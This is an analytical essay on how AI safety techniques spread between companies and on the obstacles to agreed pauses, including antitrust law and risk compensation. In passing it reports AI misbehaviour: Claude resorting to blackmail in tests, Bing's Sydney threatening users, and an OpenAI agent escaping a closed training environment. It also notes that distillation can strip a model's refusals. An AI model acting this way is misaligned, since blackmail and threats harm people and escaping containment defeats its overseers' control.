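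The safety research that companies publish also clusters in a few subjects. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39% of them and interpretability for 24%. None of the papers covered controlling models that might be working against their developers, and none was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. Some subjects may look more neglected than they are because companies have good reason not to publish work on them. Research on resisting attacks, for example, could help the attackers.

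### Embargoes and whether safety research escapes them

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Financial Times reported the change in April, relying on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting to protect the company's lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management held some papers back for up to six months and barred others, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad.

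DeepMind's publication rules seem to cover some safety research. The Financial Times's sources said that the company had become wary of papers that made Gemini look less safe than its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that research might have helped Google commercially, so protecting a technical lead can't be the only motive.

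Six months is a long delay compared with how quickly some safety techniques spread. Google DeepMind's version of sparse autoencoders came out about seven months after the first paper on using them to interpret language models. Delaying that first paper by six months could have nearly doubled the time rivals took to benefit.

Google DeepMind has continued to publish safety research, including its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. But its main team on catastrophic risks went almost two years between major public summaries of its work. In the more recent one, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". That could make Gemini safer but leave other companies with less published research to read.

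Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished. French-Owen had seen more work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm than on AI systems seeking power. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its work on existential risk, but that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Both could be right about different kinds of safety work. Steven Adler, who had left the company, reported pushback against research that drew attention to existential risk. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former policy researcher who said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

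No company is known to exempt safety research from review altogether, but Anthropic comes closest. One of its researchers told the same author in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but weighed the benefit against the time it took. Both accounts are anonymous and come from people with a reason to think well of their employer.

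Meta has become stricter about publishing research in general. Its Fundamental AI Research laboratory had long published freely, but Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reported that the company had added another review before publication. Some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

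Much safety research probably goes unpublished simply because writing a good paper takes weeks, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth the effort. Publishing can also bring bad press. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, a reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that news articles had vilified the model and so punished the company for being open. Other companies could easily have learned from this to keep such results private.

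### How long each kind of research takes to spread

If companies guard capability research more closely, it should take longer to reach their rivals. The best-documented cases don't show this.

| Technique | Kind | First public result | Documented use at another company | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning for language models | Safety | OpenAI, September 2019 | DeepMind and Anthropic, early 2022 | About 30 months |
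| AI feedback | Safety | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google's Gemini, December 2023 | 12 months |
| Direct preference optimisation | Safety | Stanford, May 2023 | Mistral and DeepSeek, January 2024 | About 7 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Safety | Outside researchers, September 2023 | DeepMind, April 2024; OpenAI, June 2024 | 7 to 9 months |
| The transformer | Capability | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 12 months |
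| Reasoning models | Capability | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek, November 2024; Google, December 2024; Anthropic, February 2025 | 2 to 5 months |

Reasoning models spread fastest, although OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. Rivals could try the model and see that the approach worked, and some had probably begun similar research before its release. A company has to show customers a new capability to sell it, which also shows rivals what is possible. Many safety techniques are not visible in the product. For example, a customer can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer used sparse autoencoders to check it.

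The dates also make capability research appear to spread faster than it did. OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about ten months, so DeepSeek was roughly a year behind OpenAI's first internal version. The date for preference learning, by contrast, is that of an early paper with unconvincing results. Companies also announce new capabilities quickly, while a safety technique may be in use for months before anyone mentions it. With these corrections, the two kinds of research look much more alike, and six cases are too few to detect a small difference.

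The spread of a technique between companies seems to have depended more on how obviously it worked than on whether its purpose was safety. Meta, for example, moved quickly on preference learning only after ChatGPT's success.

Other evidence suggests that secrecy protects capability research only briefly. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2026 that differences in training compute explain 80 to 90% of the differences in performance between frontier models. If secret techniques gave one company a large and lasting lead, compute should explain less. Techniques could still be important, because a technique that every company uses can't explain differences between them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed one. In a market this large, a three-month lead may still give companies a strong reason to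 keep their techniques secret.

Raschka's figure comes from capability benchmark scores. A model three months behind in capability could be years behind in safety, and nobody appears to have a similar measure of how far one company's safeguards lag behind another's.

### What a copied model inherits

Capabilities can also spread without anyone sharing research. In distillation, a developer sends a model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to know how the first model was trained.

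DeepSeek demonstrated the method with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, which made the models much better at mathematics and programming. A company can do the same with a rival's model if it can get enough of that model's answers. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, and several proposals would restrict the practice by law.

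A model trained on another model's answers does not reliably inherit its safeguards. The copying company chooses the requests, and if it wants a good programming model, it will mostly ask about programming. Refusals will then be rare in the training data, and the company can delete any that appear, much as Zephyr's makers removed safety-oriented answers. Copying answers also doesn't transfer safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who look for suspicious accounts. Even a model that starts with safeguards can lose some of them. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

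Some good behaviour carries over when one model is trained to imitate another. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic but gained little factual knowledge. Their examples included a wide range of ordinary conversations, so ChatGPT's polite manner appeared throughout the data. Since then, copying a model's reasoning has proved much more effective at transferring ability. A company copying a model can get both good behaviour and ability if it asks for examples of both, but it has a commercial reason to ask only for ability.

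Efforts to prevent distillation can also hinder safety research. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The full text would have helped rivals train their own models, but it would also have let outside researchers check the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

### Whether RLHF was safety research that sped up the race

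RLHF is the hardest technique to classify because its inventors meant it as safety research, but it then helped make chatbots a commercial success. Christiano defended the decision to develop it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), two months after ChatGPT's release. The long exchange in the comments is still one of the most detailed attempts to work out how a safety technique affected the pace of AI progress. The main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

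Christiano intended RLHF as a first step toward more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems help people judge other systems. Those methods also have to learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical, so they took little interest in the harder problems that would follow. A working version of RLHF would let researchers study those problems in real systems. Christiano also thought that safety researchers who avoided anything useful would never learn how to get their ideas to work.

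#### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. RLHF let OpenAI control the chatbot's behaviour in detail, including on controversial subjects, where earlier chatbots had often embarrassed their makers. ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. ChatGPT was easy to use, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Christiano argued that training on well-written conversations would have had a very similar effect, because two earlier OpenAI models trained in different ways had differed only modestly. One had learned by imitating answers that people rated highly, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward model.

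Both models in that comparison learned from human ratings, so it tests the value of reinforcement learning, not of human judgement. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might do little for a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, which may decide whether a company is willing to release the model.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Habryka took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not commercially viable. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought the company had trained the model badly. Google had trained LaMDA without reinforcement learning, and it did not repeat itself the way Sydney did.

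#### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano thought others would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

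Habryka's best evidence was that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He excluded Anthropic because it had "in substantial parts the same employees" as OpenAI.

It was right to exclude Anthropic, because its adoption of RLHF is almost no evidence of whether people unconnected to the original work would have invented the method. Christiano recalls considering a version of the 2017 experiment with artificial feedback until Dario Amodei, who was then his manager and now runs Anthropic, argued for using real people. Anthropic's adoption of RLHF does show that people who had worked on the method still believed in it after changing employers. Google DeepMind is not independent evidence either, because it contributed to the 2017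 paper.

The better evidence comes from groups that shared no authors with these companies' projects. Böhm and colleagues' summarising model shows that other researchers could have come up with the idea, and LaMDA shows that there was another way to make a chatbot follow human judgements. Both support Christiano's view that the industry would soon have had RLHF or a substitute. But Google did not offer LaMDA to the general public until after ChatGPT's success. Habryka's argument that RLHF gave OpenAI an important advantage holds if Google waited because it couldn't trust the model's behaviour, but not if it was just being cautious.

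#### The sizes of effect they proposed

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than they seemed to. Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this unreasonable until Habryka explained that it was out of a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5% that Christiano was probably happy to accept.

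| What had the effect | Whose estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Habryka's estimate was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building very powerful AI, making each dollar three to five times as effective as other AI investment. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. His estimate for the technique was therefore at least four to eight weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's "few days", although Christiano was estimating one person's contribution. Both acknowledged that these figures are guesses. Spending on AI has since grown enormously, but that doesn't show which estimate was closer, because nobody knows how much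 of the spending would have happened anyway.

Christiano also argued that a delay would have had drawbacks. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they found out. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he thought slowing down early would gain little. Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors than about a difference of weeks. He expected regulation to become much harder with Google and Microsoft both racing.

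Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work RLHF was supposed to enable did not succeed with models as large as GPT-3, and began to work only later. He had expected it to work with models about a hundred times smaller. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

### Which safety research spreads fastest

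RLHF spread slowly while it was mainly a research project, then quickly once it had helped to sell a product. Product value also explains much of the variation in how other safety techniques spread. A company will adopt a technique sooner if it makes its products more valuable, but will also be more reluctant to tell its rivals about it.

| Type of safety research | Papers among the 80 | Value to the product | Likely spread |
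|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI feedback | 31 | High | Fast once published |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect | Fast between research teams, slower into products |
| Robustness | 10 | High for sensitive uses | Wide adoption, with details kept private |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Low, but useful to regulators | Fast for tools, slow for embarrassing results |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Low | Slow unless the law requires it |
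| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | Low at present | Slow |

The counts and much of the reasoning about value come from Delaney and colleagues, who asked how each type of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. Within human feedback research, they expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits, such as RLHF, and to neglect more speculative ones, such as debate. The last column also draws on the histories of individual techniques.

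Methods that help people supervise very capable models may spread more through researchers who change employers than through papers. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* noted that this work makes up a large part of the companies' safety research and is also quite useful for capabilities, so the companies probably don't want to publish it by default. Rivals would adopt it quickly if they knew about it.

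Interpretability research spreads easily because it gives rivals little immediate commercial advantage and good papers help a company recruit. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers among the 80. Delaney and colleagues thought this might have more to do with the company's history and values than with industry-wide incentives. Evaluations also spread easily as software, but companies have reasons to make their own tests easy and to keep quiet about failing them.

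Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect three subjects: risks from interactions between AI systems, entirely new designs that are safe from the start, and models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The prediction about misbehaving models has not held up well at Anthropic, which has published several such studies and released material to help others reproduce them. Publishing this work brings a company little commercial benefit and may frighten the public, so a company's values can outweigh its incentives.

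Techniques that make a model more expensive or less capable are likely to spread the most slowly, even if they are easy to understand. Any company can keep its models' reasoning readable, for example, but it may have to give up a more efficient design that its rivals are free to use. A company that discovers such a safeguard and decides not to use it also has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would invite people to ask why its own models don't have it.

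## What the spread of techniques means for coordination between companies

Learning a safety technique is a different problem from agreeing to make sacrifices for safety, though people who call for cooperation between AI companies often treat the two as one.

A company can benefit from a shared method even if its rivals don't use it. Meta's safety comparisons made Llama 2 safer regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic did next. But a restraint, such as a promise to delay training a more capable model, works only if rivals keep it too. Otherwise the careful company falls behind, and a rival builds the dangerous model slightly later than the careful company would have.

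### What a restraint needs that a method does not

Amanda Askell has described the pressure to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites her work alongside a 2023 open letter that asked every AI company to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company paused.

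In June 2026 Anthropic set out what an effective pause would require, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

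Shared safety techniques help with parts of coordinating a pause. The test that triggers the pause must be one whose results every company accepts, and companies that already use the same tests have some common ground. Checking compliance takes people who know how a training run works and where a company might hide one, and someone who has worked at two of the companies is a good candidate. But a company can't learn from joint papers or former colleagues what a rival will do next month, after the rival has lost customers to a competitor's new model.

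### When a safety technique makes companies go faster

Unless something restrains them, companies may offset the benefit of a shared safety technique by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Robert Trager of Oxford University and several coauthors modelled this for AI in 2022. In their models, competing developers choose how much to invest in safety and in performance. A discovery that lets developers achieve the same safety with less investment can lead them to pursue performance so much harder that little or none of the benefit remains.

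Suppose risk is proportional to speed, and a technique halves the risk per unit of speed. If companies then go 50% faster, total risk falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If they double their speed, total risk stays the same (0.5 × 2 = 1).

A small invented contest shows why companies might go all the way to doubling. Two companies compete for a prize worth $10 billion, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. Each unit of speed, from either company, adds *r* to the chance of an accident that would cost both of them $100 billion. If the first company's speed is *s*₁ and the second's is *s*₂, the first expects to make, in billions:

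10 × *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂) − 100 × *r* × (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

The first company keeps speeding up until the extra chance of winning is worth no more than the extra risk. That happens when 10 × *s*₂ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)² equals 100 × *r*. Because the companies are identical, they end up at the same speed, 1 / (40 × *r*).

If *r* is 1%, each company chooses a speed of 2.5, and the chance of an accident is 5%. If a technique cuts *r* to 0.5%, each company doubles its speed to 5, and the chance of an accident is still 5%. The companies don't benefit either, because in both cases each expects to gain $5 billion from the prize and to lose $5 billion to the risk.

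Suppose instead that both companies had agreed to stay at 2.5 after adopting the technique. The chance of an accident would fall to 2.5%, and each company would expect to make $2.5 billion. But if one sped up to about 4.6 while the other kept its word, the first would expect $2.9 billion and the other nothing. In this model, the technique is worth having only with a limit on speed, and it doesn't remove the temptation to break that limit.

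Real companies probably can't speed up this much, because chips and researchers are expensive. If each unit of speed also costs a company $1 billion, the same technique makes both companies only a third faster, and the risk falls by a third. But a technique can increase risk if it makes a company willing to do something it had ruled out. A developer that would never release a model with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident might release it once the technique lowers the chance to 5%, and the risk from that model rises from zero to 5%.

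Nobody seems to have measured how much AI companies speed up in response to better safety techniques. The dispute over whether RLHF sped up the AI race shows how hard that would be even for one technique.

### How written risk policies spread and then weakened

Written risk policies contain a method and a restraint, which have had different histories. In September 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, proposed that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for, what protections each ability would call for, and when they would stop. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and thanked ARC Evals for its help. ARC Evals was led by Beth Barnes and began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Barnes and Christiano were both former OpenAI researchers.

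OpenAI published its own risk framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments helped spread the idea to other companies. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write risk frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs around the February 2025 deadline. California then passed a law requiring the largest developers to have one.

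Risk policies spread from one company to at least seven in about 17 months, while preference learning for language models took about 30 months to reach the first two rival companies. A risk policy is a document, so another company can copy its structure with little work, and the deadline gave companies a reason not to delay.

The promise to stop has lasted less well. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause capability work unilaterally under certain conditions. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) attributes that change to competitive pressure. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team.

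Competition explains why the two parts fared differently. A company can test its models and publish the results whatever its rivals do. When it promises to stop, it is counting on the others to stop too, but each company had made that promise separately.

### Whether former colleagues can trust each other

People who have worked together should find a restraint easier to negotiate than strangers. They use the same terms for the same dangers, know whom to call at the other company, and can judge whether a claim about how it trains its models is plausible.

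Employees have already organised across company lines. In February 2026, when the US Department of War was pressuring Anthropic, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the company. They wrote that the department's strategy would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI development if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic. Employees can learn from such letters what staff at other companies want, which helps companies agree on restraint, but most signatories cannot commit their employers.

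Recruitment can also push companies to match one another's practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This spreads the practice to companies where the candidates never worked. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates might name a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they fit in, and so mislead the other company about what recruits want. Few companies would give up a commercial lead to please recruits, so the effect is probably strongest for practices that require little commercial sacrifice.

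Knowing each other well can also lead researchers at different companies to distrust one another. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its executives. They brought preference learning to a new company, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

Zarkesh thinks this history still shapes what Anthropic believes. The company justifies building powerful AI partly by arguing that others would do it less carefully. Its staff therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, since a better opinion would make their own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh did not fully notice this bias until after leaving. This is one person's account, though Zarkesh also gives Anthropic credit for several costly decisions. The argument would apply to any company whose founders left a rival because they thought it was careless.

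### The exchanges over pacing in autumn 2026

Company leaders quickly agreed about the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Pachocki said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. A few days later, on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

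In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan for Anthropic and the industry. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement with countries such as China. He thought slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

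OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a closed training environment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

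#### OpenAI shows its rivals where it stands

In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Pachocki proposed that companies use the score to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. His post linked to Amodei's September essay.

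In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have known this if OpenAI had kept the data private.

Zarkesh called the release "a true olive branch" because AI companies guard few things more closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. The release contained information about capabilities, the research that companies have most reason to hide. Rivals may need to exchange more of this information to agree on a pace, even if they already share all their safety techniques.

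Perplexity has drawbacks as a common measure. Zarkesh points out that it is a weak indicator of the harm a model can do, because the harm also depends on later training and on filters outside the model. OpenAI may also expect a perplexity limit to suit it better than its rivals. And because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, rivals can't calculate the same score without that text. If they had it, they could train on it. An outside evaluator could hold the test data, but the companies would first have to agree on the evaluator.

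#### Two statements on the same day

On 30 November both companies announced what they wanted to limit. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

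Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

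Anthropic and OpenAI agree that AI is advancing too fast and that no company should have to slow down alone, but each has done so anyway, at different times and on its own terms. Anthropic's proposed speed limit would apply to how AI helps build its successors, while OpenAI's would apply to how far a model's abilities exceed those of people, so a company could comply with one and break the other. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any mechanism and be unable to tell them apart from its commercial interests.

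Some critics think even a successful agreement between these companies would achieve too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal would probably have to include China, and former colleagues in San Francisco can do little to bring that about.

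### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

American law already discourages companies from making this kind of agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A court may well treat a promise between companies not to develop or release a product as an agreement to limit output.

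A safety purpose might not protect agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead considers several versions of a scheme in which, when one developer's model fails a safety test, others pause work on similar models. How much risk a company takes depends on the design of the pause.

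| Design of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain; easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Companies sign an agreement with one another | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| A law requires every company to stop at a set threshold | Little, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

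Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold. They would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

By 21 September, nine days after the four companies endorsed a slower pace, they faced a lawsuit accusing them of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, but even a weak case can take years to defend, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damages.

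#### Guidelines, the inquiry and the Frontier Model Forum

Guidelines from 2000 gave companies some reassurance by explaining how the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would judge collaborations between competitors, and by describing some that were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

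In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several think tanks urged them to cover AI safety. By late summer the agencies had issued no guidance on the subject. An existing law protects joint research but not agreements that limit output. Its notification process also suits formal contracts better than a same-day warning from one researcher to a counterpart.

Leading AI companies exchange safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither are any start-ups. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how cautious the forum has been even about stopping Chinese companies from copying its members' models, which all the members want to do. They could compare suspicious accounts,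 network addresses and patterns of requests. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members had taken a conservative approach even to discussing how to detect copying, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

### The 2026 bill and the case against an exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, together with a Republican and a Democrat from the House. The bill would protect companies that share information or help one another to address six kinds of risk:

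- Theft or weaponisation of AI, including copying through distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.
- Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- Certain serious risks to critical infrastructure.
- A large loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off.
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above.
- Weak security that exposes a model to one of these dangers or to one of the four countries.

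Besides sharing, the bill would protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before starting such a delay. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could still ask a judge to stop them.

The bill's supporters use a 2015 cybersecurity law as their model. In 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies were still uncertain, because a statement from federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Congress passed explicit protection 20 months later. Members of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security for doing the same with AI, though the institute also advised the bill's sponsors. In September Amodei still thought some forms of coordination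 were legally difficult without government support.

The case against an antitrust exemption starts with the ordinary reason for antitrust law. If four companies agree to slow down, they no longer have to fear one another's next release, so they can spend less on research while charging customers the same, even if they are sincerely worried about safety. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but also thinks that suspicion of agreements between competitors is well founded and that AI companies deserve no general exemption.

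A legal requirement would avoid much of this problem. It would bind companies that refuse to join an agreement, and the limit would be set by legislators rather than by the companies that profit from it. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation of this kind, with evaluators and speed limits among its principles.

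Antitrust law may also be a smaller obstacle than the companies suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, and the forum's members exchange some information. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, but says that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. If those matter more, the bill would remove an excuse for not cooperating but lead to few agreements.

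Its protection is also narrow, because a company could use it only as a defence after being sued. Few companies could easily prove that safety was their only purpose. For example, stopping a Chinese company from copying an American company's model protects the public from misuse, but it also protects the American company's sales. A perplexity limit that happened to favour OpenAI would raise the same difficulty.

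### The cryptography statement of December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have coordinated on one dangerous discovery. On 5 December 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both also brought their own switch to newer, unaffected standards forward to the first half of 2027.

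The two companies' interests were unusually well aligned, because withholding an attack from publication loses neither of them customers and both depend on systems that an attacker could break. Each could also see at once if the other broke its word by publishing, whereas a company that secretly resumed training a model would be much harder to catch. The companies also had a custom to follow, since security researchers have long warned the people affected by a flaw before publishing it.

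The separate discoveries gave the companies another reason to act together. Once two companies have found such weaknesses independently, neither can assume that a third will not, and the same is true of many capabilities. Keeping quiet therefore offers only temporary protection, which is one reason the companies want everyone to replace the vulnerable systems.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause.
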